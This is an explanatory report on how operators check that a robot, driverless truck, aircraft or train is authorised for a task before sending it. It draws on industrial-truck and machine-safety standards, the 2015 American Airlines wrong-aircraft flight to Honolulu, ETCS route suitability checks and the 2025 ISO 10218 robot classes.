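# Checking that a robot or vehicle is authorised for a task before it is sent

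## What is checked before a machine is sent, and what a mistake costs

Dispatch is the decision to commit a particular machine to a particular task or trip. Fleet operators make this decision many times a day. An airline assigns an aircraft to a flight, warehouse software gives a mobile robot a shelf to fetch, and a ride-hailing company sends a driverless car to a passenger. Before the machine moves, a person or a program must establish that the machine, in its current state, may do this task in this place and under these conditions. Aviation, factory robotics, drone regulation and driverless driving each have their own version of the check, with their own forms and vocabulary. A routing error means assigning a task to the wrong machine, or a machine to the wrong place or route.

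Suppose a driverless truck has to carry a 1,200-kilogram pallet from a loading dock to a packing hall, along a corridor that people also use on foot. Its motor is strong enough and its map includes the corridor, but this doesn't mean that anyone is allowed to send it.

### Capability and authorisation

Capability is what a machine can physically and technically do in its current state. Authorisation is permission for a given machine to do a given task under stated conditions, granted by someone entitled to do so. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a governance proposal from the company Wybe Labs, calls confusing the two a category error, since being able to administer medication does not give a robot permission to do so in a clinic.

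A fork truck may be able to lift a pallet in a room it is not allowed to enter. *Powered industrial trucks*, a regulation of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), sorts trucks into eleven types by power source and built-in safeguards, and requires a site to classify its atmosphere before considering which truck to use there. An ordinary electric truck, type E, may work in general storage. Where acetone vapour can reach an ignitable concentration, only type EX may enter, a truck whose electrical fittings suit that atmosphere. Where hydrogen reaches a hazardous concentration, no powered truck may enter.

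A machine's capability can also change. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international safety standard for driverless trucks, numbered ISO 3691-4, distinguishes a truck's rated capacity from its actual capacity. Rated capacity assumes a standard lift height and is used to compare different manufacturers' trucks. Actual capacity applies to a particular truck "as equipped", with its own mast, its attachments and the real position of the load's centre. A truck rated at 1,500 kilograms might lift only 1,100 once a mechanic has fitted a long attachment. If the fleet database lists only the rated capacity, the dispatcher has the wrong figure before checking whether the truck is permitted to do the task.

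### Four conditions that must hold together

The check is a conjunction. An operator may send the truck only if

- it meets the task's requirements in its present state (capability),
- it holds permission for the task (authorisation),
- the place, load, weather and traffic are within the limits of that permission (conditions), and
- the tests and analyses behind the permission still apply to its present hardware and software (evidence).

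Standards seldom list the four together. The nearest published match is a list in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the company Xspark AI and several universities. It describes "runtime admission", a gate between what a robot's software proposes and what the robot may carry out. The gate checks the task's fit with the robot's capability; the robot's identity, configuration and health; environmental conditions; permissions and human supervision; the availability of monitoring, protection and fallback; and the validity of the evidence. It can then allow the task, restrict it, deny it or escalate it to someone else. The survey also treats admission as continuing after start-up, so runtime monitoring must keep checking the same assumptions until the task is done.

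Each condition can fail while the other three hold.

A capability check fails when the load or the truck differs from the record. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) says that, under the 2023 standard, a driverless truck's brakes should be able to stop it within the range at which it detects people. A pallet heavier than its labelled weight lengthens the stopping distance, so the truck may hit someone even if it detects them in good time. Ordinary wear can also lengthen the stopping distance, which is one reason OSHA requires trucks to be examined at least daily before going into service, and after every shift if they run round the clock. If the result doesn't reach the software that assigns jobs, the software may still send out a truck that failed the examination.

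Authorisation errors usually occur when one robot's permission is copied to another. Under the scheme that Eide and Holt propose, a grant covers one identified robot for one class of task at one site, so it does not extend to an identical robot in the next building. Fleet software that stores permissions by model will miss this distinction. It will also miss a user's unapproved modification of a single truck. OSHA forbids users from making modifications that affect capacity or safe operation without the manufacturer's prior written approval.

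A condition can stop being met because the place has changed. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's guide to the previous edition of the truck standard, a truck may travel along a corridor at its rated speed if it has more than 500 millimetres of clearance on both sides and ahead, and person detection is active. With detection muted, the limit falls to 0.3 metres per second, and the area counts as an operating hazard zone that needs floor markings or extra warnings. A stack of empty crates left against one wall can leave too little clearance for rated speed, even though the truck is unchanged. A cold store at the far end can also cause a condition to fail, because the guide gives 5 °C as the lowest normal indoor temperature and the standard's scope excludes the added hazards of freezer work.

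Outdated evidence is the hardest failure to notice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that can affect the evidence, including firmware updates, sensor replacement or recalibration, new tools and payloads, network and cloud-service changes, and new users. If a technician replaces a truck's laser scanner overnight, the truck drives the next morning exactly as it did before and its permission is still in the database, but the evidence that it stops in time may no longer be valid. The survey recommends an impact analysis after each change rather than complete recertification every time, with targeted tests for a minor change and a renewed evaluation for a change to the machine's body, physical authority or core behaviour.

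Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing another. A truck with twice the necessary lifting capacity still cannot be sent into the solvent store if it lacks permission to enter.

### Tiers, operating domains, safety functions and safety cases

Permission often comes in tiers. Eide and Holt number theirs from A0, full remote control by a person, to A5, open autonomy, but give no way for a robot to qualify for A5. The same robot can hold a high tier in a warehouse and a low one in a care home. A robot begins with a provisional grant. To earn a full grant for conditional autonomy in an institution, it needs at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours (one in 400 hours) and no unresolved near-miss or injury. If the robot's record later deteriorates, the scheme suspends the grant and lowers it by one tier without a human decision. The scheme is a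 company's proposal, open for comment, and Eide and Holt say that its thresholds have no empirical validation. Although 400 hours can show that a robot rarely needs help, they cannot show much about an accident that might happen once in a million hours.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which an automated driving system's developer designed it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, whose domain is motorway traffic jams at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. Outside that domain, the driver drives. A company may open only part of the domain to its vehicles at a given time, and that part is the approved scope of operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that a label such as "indoor operation"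 is far too broad for robots that handle objects, because a test with one gripper, payload or workspace does not support use with another.

A safety function is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The truck's person detection is a safety function, but the program that picks its most economical route normally is not. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German Social Accident Insurance, lists what the designer has to specify for each safety function: the event that triggers it, the reaction it must produce, the time allowed, the operating modes in which it must be active, the reliability it needs, and the conditions for a restart. For the truck's person detection, the trigger is an object in the detection field and the reaction is a standstill. The 2020 text, as quoted in *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance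 in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), requires the truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, but expressly excludes a person who steps into its path.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its most useful part for dispatch is the wording of the claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that the claim identify the software and model versions, the tasks, the machine and its tools, the operating domain and the acceptable level of risk. It also proposes including in the argument which changes call for restriction or fresh validation. A dispatcher can compare a claim this specific with the truck at the dock, which a bare statement that the truck is safe would not allow.

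### How ISO 13849-1 decides how reliable a protection must be

ISO 13849-1 is the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems. Under the standard, every safety function has a required performance level, a grade from a to e for how reliably the control system must perform it. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the accident insurers' research institute, explains how to derive this level under the 2015 edition. The designer considers the hazard as if the safety function did not exist and determines three things about it.

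Severity is either slight, meaning a normally reversible injury, or serious, meaning an irreversible injury or death. Exposure is frequent if people reach into the danger zone more than once every fifteen minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there; otherwise it is rare. Avoidance is either possible under specific conditions or scarcely possible. These choices give eight combinations, which the standard arranges in a branching diagram called the risk graph. In Certifico's reproduction, the branches are labelled a, b, b, c, c, d, d, e from low risk to high. The table matches these letters to the failure rates that Hauke and colleagues give.

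| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in | Hazards that call for this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | slight, rare, scarcely avoidable; or slight, frequent, avoidable |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | slight, frequent, scarcely avoidable; or serious, rare, avoidable |
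| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | serious, rare, scarcely avoidable; or serious, frequent, avoidable |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | serious, frequent, scarcely avoidable |

To get the grade, a system must have a low failure rate, and its designer must also guard against faults in software and specification, which component statistics don't measure.

In the corridor, a loaded truck can crush a foot or kill, so the possible injury is serious. People walk there all day, so exposure is frequent. With half a metre free on either side and a truck at moderate speed, a person can usually step away. Those answers lead to level d, and TÜV Rheinland reports that the 2020 truck standard also requires d for both person detection and the control of the brakes. (The parking brake needs only b.) If the walls left no room to step aside, the same graph would give e. At the weak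 end of level d, a truck would have about one dangerous failure per million hours, or 114 years of continuous running, so a hundred trucks would have about one a year.

The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 keeps the graph but tightens its use. DGUV explains that whether a person can avoid the hazard now depends on five factors. Any one of three can rule out avoidance if it is unfavourable: how fast the hazard arises, whether there is room to escape, and whether a person can perceive the danger. The other two, the users' skill and the complexity of the machine's operation, count only in combination with other factors. Designers now assume by default that the hazardous event will occur. They may still go down one level if they can show that its probability is low, but they must justify and document the decision.

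Hauke and colleagues give the example of a paper-cutting guillotine whose operator repeatedly pushes stacks of paper under the blade by hand. The safety functions need level e because the operator is continuously exposed to a blade that can amputate and falls too fast to dodge. Accidents on comparable guillotines are few, but Hauke and colleagues do not accept this as grounds for level d, because those guillotines already have level e protection and the good record may be the result. Similarly, the absence of routing accidents in a fleet does not show that the dispatch check is unnecessary, because the check may have prevented them.

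An operator could also cut a hand on the guillotine's blade while it is at rest. The designers mechanically linked the parts to make the clamping bar cover the raised blade, so no safety function is necessary for this hazard. When setting a level, the designer may count on protection that works independently of the control system, and on other safety functions.

### The cost rule

Most wrong dispatches hurt nobody. For example, a truck arrives, cannot lift the pallet, and somebody sends another. In such cases, a simple calculation shows how sure a dispatcher has to be before sending a machine.

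Let p be the probability that the assignment is wrong, L the loss from a wrong dispatch, and C the cost of holding back a sound one. Sending the truck has an expected loss of pL. Holding it back costs C only if the assignment was sound, so the expected cost of holding is (1 − p)C. The dispatcher should send only if

pL < (1 − p)C,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p < C / (C + L).

For illustration, if a needless delay costs 20 and a wrong dispatch costs 200,000, in any currency, the threshold is 20 / 200,020, or about 1 in 10,000. If the worst outcome were a wasted trip costing 200, the threshold would be 20 / 220, and the dispatcher could reasonably send a truck even with a 9 per cent chance that the dispatch was wrong. The same software should therefore behave differently for the two jobs, even when the estimated chance of error is the same.

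At the threshold of one error in 10,000, sending a truck is worth no more than leaving it parked. A fleet that makes 10,000 assignments a day, each exactly at the threshold, sends one machine wrongly per day on average and loses 200,000. Holding back all 10,000 assignments would also cost about 200,000. The threshold can therefore only be a ceiling for a single assignment, and the fleet's average error rate has to be much lower. At one error in a million, the fleet sends a machine wrongly about once every hundred days and loses an average of 2,000 a day.

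On the same figures, a filter that wrongly blocks one sound job in a hundred stops about a hundred jobs a day, which costs 2,000 a day. It pays for itself if it prevents more than one wrong dispatch every hundred days.

The dispatcher can often check further before deciding, for example by weighing the pallet or asking a supervisor. A check that always gave the right answer would be worth up to the smaller of pL and (1 − p)C. When p is 1 in 100,000, that is 2, so sending a person to the dock would be a waste. At the threshold, it is almost 20. Extra checking is worth most when the dispatcher is nearly indifferent between sending and holding, which is a good reason for an admission gate to have an "escalate" outcome as well as yes and no.

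The value of p is hard to establish. When a check covers four conditions, their error rates add up, so the average per condition has to stay below about 1 in 40,000 to keep the total below 1 in 10,000. Werling and colleagues use a standard Bayesian estimate that gives a sensor a failure probability of 1 in 1,002 if it has missed no pedestrian in 1,000 representative encounters. By the same arithmetic, a dispatch check needs about 10,000 representative assignments without an error before anyone can put its error rate at 1 in 10,000, and the count may have to start again after a software update.

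Testing each sensor separately can reduce the number of tests needed. Three sensors that missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians out of 1,000, combined so that any two can trigger the brakes, have a joint failure probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the combined system as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. This saving assumes that camera, lidar and radar fail independently. Dispatch checks are often not independent. If the weight, permission and software version all come from one fleet database, a single stale record can make several answers wrong at once, so comparing them proves little.

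### Why injury is not left to the calculation

Standards and regulations require more than this calculation when a mistake could kill someone. The algebra alone would allow L to stand for a death, so an operator could choose a sum for a life, add the legal costs, and send trucks into the corridor whenever p was below the threshold.

Usually one party saves C and another bears L. The warehouse gains from a prompt delivery, while the packer in the corridor carries the risk and has no say in the decision. The rule also makes safety depend on how busy the site is. If the cost of delay rises tenfold, the tolerable probability of a wrong dispatch rises almost tenfold too, although the packer is no less vulnerable. The result is also only as accurate as the estimate of p, which nobody knows precisely at these levels.

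The risk graph sets the required level from severity, exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm. The cost of downtime is not a factor, so a designer who needs level d must reach it even if it is expensive. OSHA's rule on truck loads likewise makes no exception for urgent orders: "Only loads within the rated capacity of the truck shall be handled."

Safety engineers do use probabilities and expected values. Exposure and avoidance are rough probabilities, as is the optional step down for an unlikely event. Werling and colleagues cite a definition of risk as expected harm and estimate it by simulation. But they fix a risk acceptance criterion when they define the product, before the design begins, and the finished system has to meet it. They use the calculation to check whether the vehicle is under that limit, not to weigh the limit against late arrivals. The same order suits dispatch, where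 the limits on injury first remove the assignments that nobody may make, and the cost rule then chooses among the rest.

### When the dispatch check is itself a safety function

Whether the dispatch check needs its own performance level depends on what happens after it gives a wrong answer. Suppose the fleet manager, the software that assigns jobs and routes to a group of mobile robots, sends the truck down the wrong corridor, where people are walking. If the truck's own detection and brakes work at performance level d and suit that corridor, the truck stops and the pallet is late, and the cost rule can deal with the error. If no independent protection on the machine would prevent the harm, the check is by definition a safety function, whatever the software is called, though for dispatch this is seldom explicit in the standards. ISO 3691-4 counts traffic control among the components of a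 driverless truck system, but that definition alone assigns it no level of reliability.

The solvent store is the clearest case, because an ordinary truck's scanner detects people and obstacles but not acetone vapour. If the fleet manager sends a type E truck there, its motor could ignite the vapour even if every protective device on board works perfectly. Only a correct assignment or a barrier at the door can prevent such a fire.

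A less obvious danger arises when the truck's own protection depends on dispatch data. The 2020 truck standard, as quoted in *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, allows a truck to select its detection field automatically by speed, direction or load size. If the fleet manager supplies the wrong load width, the scanner may cover a strip narrower than the pallet, and the overhanging edge can strike someone outside that strip. DGUV reports that, under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, when the selection of an operating mode enables or disables safety functions, that selection is itself a safety function. By the same reasoning, a job message that shrinks or mutes a detection field should be treated the same way.

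An error rate that satisfies the cost rule will not satisfy a performance level. Suppose the 10,000 daily assignments are spread across 200 trucks running day and night, so that each truck receives about two an hour. At one error in 10,000, each truck has about 2 × 10⁻⁴ wrong assignments an hour. If every wrong assignment is dangerous, that rate is too high even for level a, and level d would require fewer than one error in about two million assignments, or about one in the whole fleet every 200 days. If only one wrong assignment in a hundred endangers anybody, level d would require fewer than one error in about 20,000 assignments.

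Few companies will want to build scheduling software to that standard. They can instead add protection that does not depend on the fleet manager, as the guillotine's designers did for the resting blade. For example, a gate at the solvent store could open only for type EX trucks, or a load sensor on the truck could block travel when the pallet is too heavy. The fleet manager can then be ordinary software. However, the protection must have established reliability, and for some machines no such protection is available yet.

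*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes such a machine, a Unitree G1 walking humanoid that moved small cubes at Siemens in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain across the open side. A protective stop makes a conventional machine safe by cutting its power, but a walking humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. It therefore has to keep balancing under the control of its own software. Established methods can grade the light curtain and the safety controller up to the moment the stop command leaves the controller. The robot's response after that has no failure rate, and so no performance level. The robot also stops for obstacles that its onboard lidar detects, but Ding and colleagues leave this out of the safety argument because nobody has established how reliable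 it is. If an operator sent the same robot down the pallet corridor by mistake, it would have no graded stop on board to protect anyone there. The site would have to keep people out by some other means, or the check that the corridor is empty would itself have to meet the required performance level.

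## Matching aircraft and trains to their routes

Airlines match individual aircraft to routes every day under detailed rules, and they still make errors. On 31 August 2015, American Airlines Flight 31 carried passengers from Los Angeles to Honolulu in an Airbus A321 that was not approved for the route. The aircraft had enough range and landed safely, but it lacked the ETOPS certification that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for American's flights to Hawaii. ETOPS originally stood for extended twin-engine operations, and its rules cover flights that go far from any airport where the aircraft could land.

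### Two versions of one aircraft

American Airlines flew the A321S on ordinary routes and the A321H to Hawaii, and passengers could not tell them apart. According to Cranky Flier's *American Really Screwed Up When It Sent the Wrong Airplane to Hawai’i* (2015), a post on an airline-industry blog, the only physical differences were the A321H's extra medical oxygen tank and extra fire-suppression canisters in the hold. The A321S also carried life rafts, because it flew across the Gulf of Mexico. HeraldNet's *American Airlines accidentally flew the wrong plane from L.A. to Hawaii* (2015), a reprint of a Washington Post report, quotes the aviation journalist Brian Sumers on why American kept both. He said that certification is complicated and that an airline has no reason to go through it for aircraft that will not fly long routes over water.

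The A321H had entered service on 18 August, thirteen days before the error. Until then American had flown the route with a Boeing 757, so an A321 at the Honolulu gate would have looked out of place. From 18 August, any version of the A321 looked normal there. This may have contributed to the error, but American would not say what caused it.

According to Cranky Flier, maintenance staff, dispatchers, ground crew and pilots could all have noticed that the plane was not an ETOPS aircraft. American marks "ETOPS" on the nose gear of its ETOPS aircraft, so anyone who checked there would have seen that the word was missing. Flight attendants check the medical oxygen but do not count the bottles.

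Reports disagree about when someone noticed the mistake. An American Airlines spokesman told CNN, whose report appeared on the local news site GantNews, that "someone on the ground" realised after departure. The airline told the crew and the FAA, and the flight continued. Cranky Flier says the discovery came slightly past the halfway point, while AeroInside's *American A321 over Pacific on Aug 31st 2015* (2015) says it came in Honolulu. The spokesman's account is more direct evidence than the other two.

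American cancelled the return flight and flew the aircraft home with only crew aboard (Los Angeles Times, *American Airlines accidentally uses wrong plane for LAX-Hawaii flight*, 2015). It also revised its software to check that the right aircraft was flying the right route. HeraldNet says this software is on the plane, but Cranky Flier says it is in the dispatch system, which is more likely because the airline assigns aircraft on the ground. The FAA said it was looking into the incident and declined to comment further (Hosford, *American Airlines Admits to Plane Mistake*, 2015). None of the reports from that month gives an outcome.

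### Why an uneventful flight was a safety matter

ABC News's aviation consultant, John Nance, said that the passengers "were in no real danger" and that this was in practical terms the same aircraft. Nance was probably right about the flight's average risk, since fires in the hold are rare, but the extra equipment is there for when one happens.

The US rules show what the extra canisters are for. Section 121.633 of *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, on eCFR, the US government's online text of the regulations, covers ETOPS flights of up to 180 minutes from an airport. The airline must find the safety system on board that would run out first, which may be the fire suppression in the hold, and subtract 15 minutes from the time it lasts. The airline must not list a diversion airport that would take longer than the remaining time to reach on one engine.

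Cranky Flier describes the crossing as five hours with nowhere to divert, so at the midpoint an aircraft is about 150 minutes from land. If it flies at 85 per cent of normal speed on one engine, it needs about 176 minutes to reach land. Suppose one aircraft has 195 minutes of fire suppression and another has 60. The first may divert to airports up to 180 minutes away, so it can make the crossing. The second may divert only to airports within 45 minutes. If it lost an engine and a fire broke out in its hold at the midpoint, the suppression would run out almost two hours before it could land.

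Certification also covers maintenance. An American pilot told CNN that maintenance crews have to check and sign off all the ETOPS equipment before a flight, including the quantities of oil, crew oxygen and fire retardant. Even if the A321S had carried the extra canisters, American would have needed these checks to show that the aircraft was fit for the route.

The error also showed a weakness in American's procedures. The two aircraft were nearly identical this time, but nothing in the reports suggests the procedures would have stopped a more dangerous mismatch. Because a fire over the ocean could kill everyone on board, the cost rule cannot be used to decide how much checking is enough.

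Once the aircraft was past the midpoint, discovering the error could do little to reduce the risk, because turning back would have taken about as long as continuing, or longer. The rules require one more check in flight, before the aircraft passes the ETOPS entry point, where the long-distance part of the route begins. The airline must review the diversion airports, tell the crew about any changes, and update the flight plan if a new check of the aircraft's systems makes this necessary. This is a form of runtime monitoring, but it mainly covers weather, airports and equipment that has changed since departure. An A321S with all its equipment working could pass unless someone also checked which version it was.

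### What the dispatcher and captain sign

A scheduled US airline flight may not start unless an aircraft dispatcher, a specialist on the ground, specifically authorises it. The airline prepares a dispatch release for each flight from information the dispatcher supplies. Under section 121.663, the dispatcher and the captain may sign the release "only if they both believe that the flight can be made ...", so either can stop the flight by refusing to sign. The dispatcher may let someone else sign a particular release but may not hand over the authority to dispatch.

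The authorisation can expire during a stop at an intermediate airport. A domestic flight needs a new dispatch if it spends more than one hour on the ground. For international flights, and certain others that the rules call flag operations, the limit is six hours.

Under section 121.605, nobody may dispatch an aircraft unless it is airworthy and has the equipment required by section 121.303, the general equipment rule. The A321S may well have met this basic condition, since it was in regular service and equipped to fly over water. The obstacle was in the ETOPS rules. Section 121.624 requires the release to list enough diversion airports to keep the aircraft within its "authorized ETOPS maximum diversion time". An aircraft without ETOPS approval has no such time, so no list of airports could have made the release valid. The dispatch rules make it unlawful to send the wrong version by setting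 conditions that it cannot meet, although the rules do not explicitly describe this as a safety failure.

The authorisation depends closely on the particular flight, as the fuel rule shows. The airline calculates the fuel needed to reach a diversion airport from the worst point on the route in three cases: loss of cabin pressure, engine failure, and both together. It takes the largest figure and adds margins for wind forecast errors, ice and engine wear. The aircraft must also carry enough fuel to circle for 15 minutes before landing. The weather at each diversion airport has to be good enough throughout the period when the aircraft might land there.

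Two signatures add little protection if both people rely on the same flight plan. If the plan wrongly lists the aircraft as an A321H, they will catch the error only if one of them checks the aircraft itself, for example by reading its registration and looking it up in the list of approved aircraft.

### How a defect narrows the permission

Aircraft often have minor faults, and grounding every aircraft that has one would nearly halt airline service. The minimum equipment list states in advance which items may be out of order and under what conditions the aircraft may still fly. Under section 121.628, an aircraft may not take off with inoperable equipment unless it has an approved list and the FAA has authorised the airline to use that list. The crew must have access to the list before the flight and to a record of what is out of order, and the airline must follow every limit the list sets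 for the fault.

Suppose an aircraft's auxiliary power unit fails. This small turbine, usually in the tail, supplies electricity when the main engines cannot. An airline's list might allow the aircraft to keep flying between mainland cities but not to make an ETOPS crossing that requires the unit as a backup. The aircraft could then be authorised for Honolulu on Monday but not on Tuesday, although it would still be an A321H with the same registration.

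Legally, an approved list counts as "an approved change to the type design without requiring recertification". The safety analysis comes first, so the captain does not have to decide at the gate whether a fault matters. The list cannot include equipment that the aircraft's design approval requires and that is essential for safety in all conditions, or equipment that the airline rules require for a specific kind of operation. An airline that wants to move an aircraft with a fault in such equipment, perhaps to a repair base, needs a special flight permit.

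### Checking a train against its route by hand

Railways have a similar problem, because a train that can run on one line may be too heavy for a bridge or too wide for a tunnel on another. MDWiki's *Route availability* explains that every line in Great Britain has a number from 1 to 10, based mainly on the axle load that its track and bridges can bear. Each vehicle also has a number, and a train takes the highest number among its vehicles. The train may use a line only if its number is no higher than the line's. For example, a locomotive rated 7 with wagons rated 5 makes a train rated 7, which may not use a line rated 6.

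Besides axle load, planners check a train's weight, length and clearances. *The current process of checking capability*, a set of University of Hull slides on British freight planning, describes how planners search spreadsheets for a train's permitted weight and length, junction by junction and for each class of locomotive. The lowest value anywhere on the journey sets the limit. They then look up clearances in a separate web portal. More than 500 PDF forms allow particular services to exceed the published limits, so a planner who checks only the published figures could reject a train that has permission to run.

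European rules require a similar check before a vehicle is first used on a route. GRB's *Route Compatibility Check (RCC)* (2018), a position paper from European rail associations, gives the task to the train company, which compares the vehicle's data with a register of the infrastructure. Where the register is incomplete, the company asks the infrastructure manager. The check comes after the vehicle's general authorisation, which does not by itself show that the vehicle fits every line.

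### How a train checks the route itself

The European Train Control System (ETCS) can repeat part of this check automatically while the train is running. ETCS equipment beside the track sends the train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. It can also send route suitability data. ERA's *Route suitability data*, an entry in the glossary of the European Union Agency for Railways, says that these data allow the on-board equipment "to check its ability to run on the track". They cover three properties:

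- loading gauge, the outline that a train and its load must stay within to clear tunnels and platforms,
- traction system, the type of electricity supply, and
- axle load category, which reflects how much weight each axle puts on the track.

The check then works as follows.

1. While preparing the train, the driver or an external system enters its data into the on-board computer.
2. The trackside equipment sends a movement authority, with route suitability data for the line ahead.
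3. The on-board computer compares each property of the line with the train's stored data.
4. If a property does not match, the computer limits the movement authority so that the train has no permission to enter the unsuitable stretch.
5. The driver sees which property failed, stops the train and contacts the signaller.

The last step follows ERA's (2022) consultation draft of the operating rules, which gives three messages for the driver's screen, one for each property. Both sides also need a common vocabulary, so ERA's *Assignment of Values to ETCS Variables* (2023) includes identity numbers for the traction systems and a fixed list of loading gauges.

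Take a freight train at kilometre 30 with a movement authority to kilometre 60. A weak bridge means that the limit is lower from kilometre 42. (ETCS uses categories for axle load, but tonnes make the example easier to follow.)

| Property | Train's stored data | Line, km 30 to 42 | Line, km 42 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading gauge | GB | GB | GB |
| Traction system | 25 kV, 50 Hz | 25 kV, 50 Hz | 25 kV, 50 Hz |
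| Axle load | 22.5 tonnes | up to 22.5 tonnes | up to 20 tonnes |

The first stretch matches on all three properties. The second fails on axle load, so the train now has permission only for the first 12 kilometres, as far as kilometre 42, and the screen shows "Route unsuitable – axle load category". The signaller may be able to send the train another way.

The data have to arrive early enough for the train to stop before the bridge section. At 100 kilometres an hour, a train that slows by 0.5 metres per second every second needs about 770 metres to stop, so 12 kilometres is more than enough. If the data first arrived 500 metres before the section, the train would run about 270 metres into it even if it braked immediately.

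A person can still let the train past the point where its authority ends. Under the 2022 draft, the signaller must first check that all the conditions for the route are met and give the driver a formal instruction with any restrictions. The driver then uses an override function. In the example, the signaller would have to find out whether the bridge can carry the train.

ETCS responds more severely when its own on-board and trackside equipment are incompatible. It applies the emergency brake, and the train cannot continue under ETCS.

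### When the stored data are wrong

The automatic check has two advantages over the one that failed in Los Angeles. The on-board computer makes the same comparison every time it receives the data, however familiar the train is. It can also react before the train reaches the unsuitable stretch, whereas American's staff noticed the wrong aircraft only after it had left. But the computer compares only the three listed properties, and it relies on records rather than, for example, weighing the train.

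Suppose yard staff add a wagon with an axle load of 22.5 tonnes to a train whose stored data still give 20 tonnes. At a bridge with a 20-tonne limit, the computer finds the stored figure acceptable and shows no message, so the train crosses at 12.5 per cent above the limit. An error in the track data, such as a limit that nobody updated after an inspection, would have the same effect.

A stored figure that is too high is easier to find than one that is too low. If the stored figure is 22.5 tonnes and the true figure is 20, the train stops unnecessarily, the driver calls the signaller, and somebody has a reason to correct the record. A figure that is too low causes no delay or complaint, so it can stay in the system for months. Operators who correct their data only after a false alarm will therefore tend to miss the figures that are too low, which are the dangerous errors.

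American's software fix has the same limitation. It can stop an A321S from flying to Honolulu only if the fleet database lists that aircraft as an A321S. If someone entered it as an A321H, or if a mechanic removed a canister from a real A321H without recording it, the software would approve the flight. The word on the nose gear might expose the first mistake, but someone would have to look in the hold to discover that a canister was missing. A weighbridge at the yard exit is the equivalent check for the train, provided the yard compares the reading with the figure in the on-board computer before the train leaves.

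## Factory robots under ISO 10218, and a death at a car-parts plant

Most factory robots stay in one place while the work around them changes. A technician fits a new gripper, the line switches to a heavier part, or somebody steps into the space where the arm is about to move. Any of these can make a robot unsuitable for a job it did safely the day before.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it. Part 2 covers the robot after a company, called the integrator, has built it into a production line. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, the first since 2011. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who led the revision and works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, expected ISO to withdraw the old edition around spring 2027. The standard also covers a robot arm on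 a mobile base, but not the hazards of the base driving around.

### Class I and Class II

The new Part 1 sorts robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, a paper from Italy's national workplace insurer, give three conditions for Class I:

- the moving parts of the arm weigh 10 kilograms or less,
- the working point of the tool cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second, and
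- the arm cannot press with more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram object.

A robot that fails any one of these is in Class II. The figures refer to what the arm can physically do before any safety function limits it, so an arm that can move at 1,000 millimetres per second is in Class II even if its software holds it to 250. If the base moves during the work, its mass counts too, which puts most mobile robots in Class II.

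The class determines how reliable the robot's own safety functions must be. Class I requires at least performance level b, and Class II requires level d. Manufacturers can meet the Class II requirement with a category 3 architecture, in which a single fault does not disable the safety function. The new edition also accepts a simpler design if it has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 2.3 million hours. That limit is roughly 23 times lower than the highest failure rate allowed for Class I.

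In *Changes to ISO 10218*, a commentary from the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, Taczała (2025) expects Class I robots to handle test tubes, assemble electronics and sort light products. These robots are too weak and slow for much of the work in car factories.

### How the force test works

The manufacturer measures the greatest force with which the arm can clamp something, both downwards and sideways. Neither force may exceed 50 newtons. Ferraro and colleagues take "clamping" to mean the worst case of steady contact, in which the arm traps part of a person's body and keeps pressing.

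The limit comes from research at the University of Mainz on the onset of pain, the point at which pressure starts to hurt. Fifty newtons was below that point for every area of the body in the study. The same force hurts more on a smaller surface, so the test also assumes a minimum contact area of 0.5 square centimetres. The greatest pressure is then

50 N ÷ 0.5 cm² = 100 N/cm²,

which is also below the onset of pain. The Mainz researchers had pressed with a flat metal surface of 1.4 square centimetres, over which 50 newtons gives only about 36 N/cm². Ferraro and colleagues therefore consider the smaller area a cautious choice. However, in the final drafts of the standard they also found a table that gives 1 square centimetre, which would halve the calculated pressure, and they suggested that the published text should clarify this.

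The test establishes how hard a bare arm can press. It does not cover the tool that somebody later bolts to the end.

### Why the class does not settle the matter

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) treats the robot as "partly completed machinery". Nobody can judge whether an arm is safe for a task until it has a tool and a program. Under Part 2, the integrator assesses the robot application, which includes the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. A robot cell also includes the safeguards, the space they protect, and any obstacle that affects the risk. Light curtains, scanners or the robot's own safety functions may be enough without a fence.

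For the same reason, ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot", the usual name for an arm sold for work beside people. According to ISO, only an application can be validated as collaborative. A buyer who removes the fence because the robot was sold as collaborative has mistaken a capability for an authorisation.

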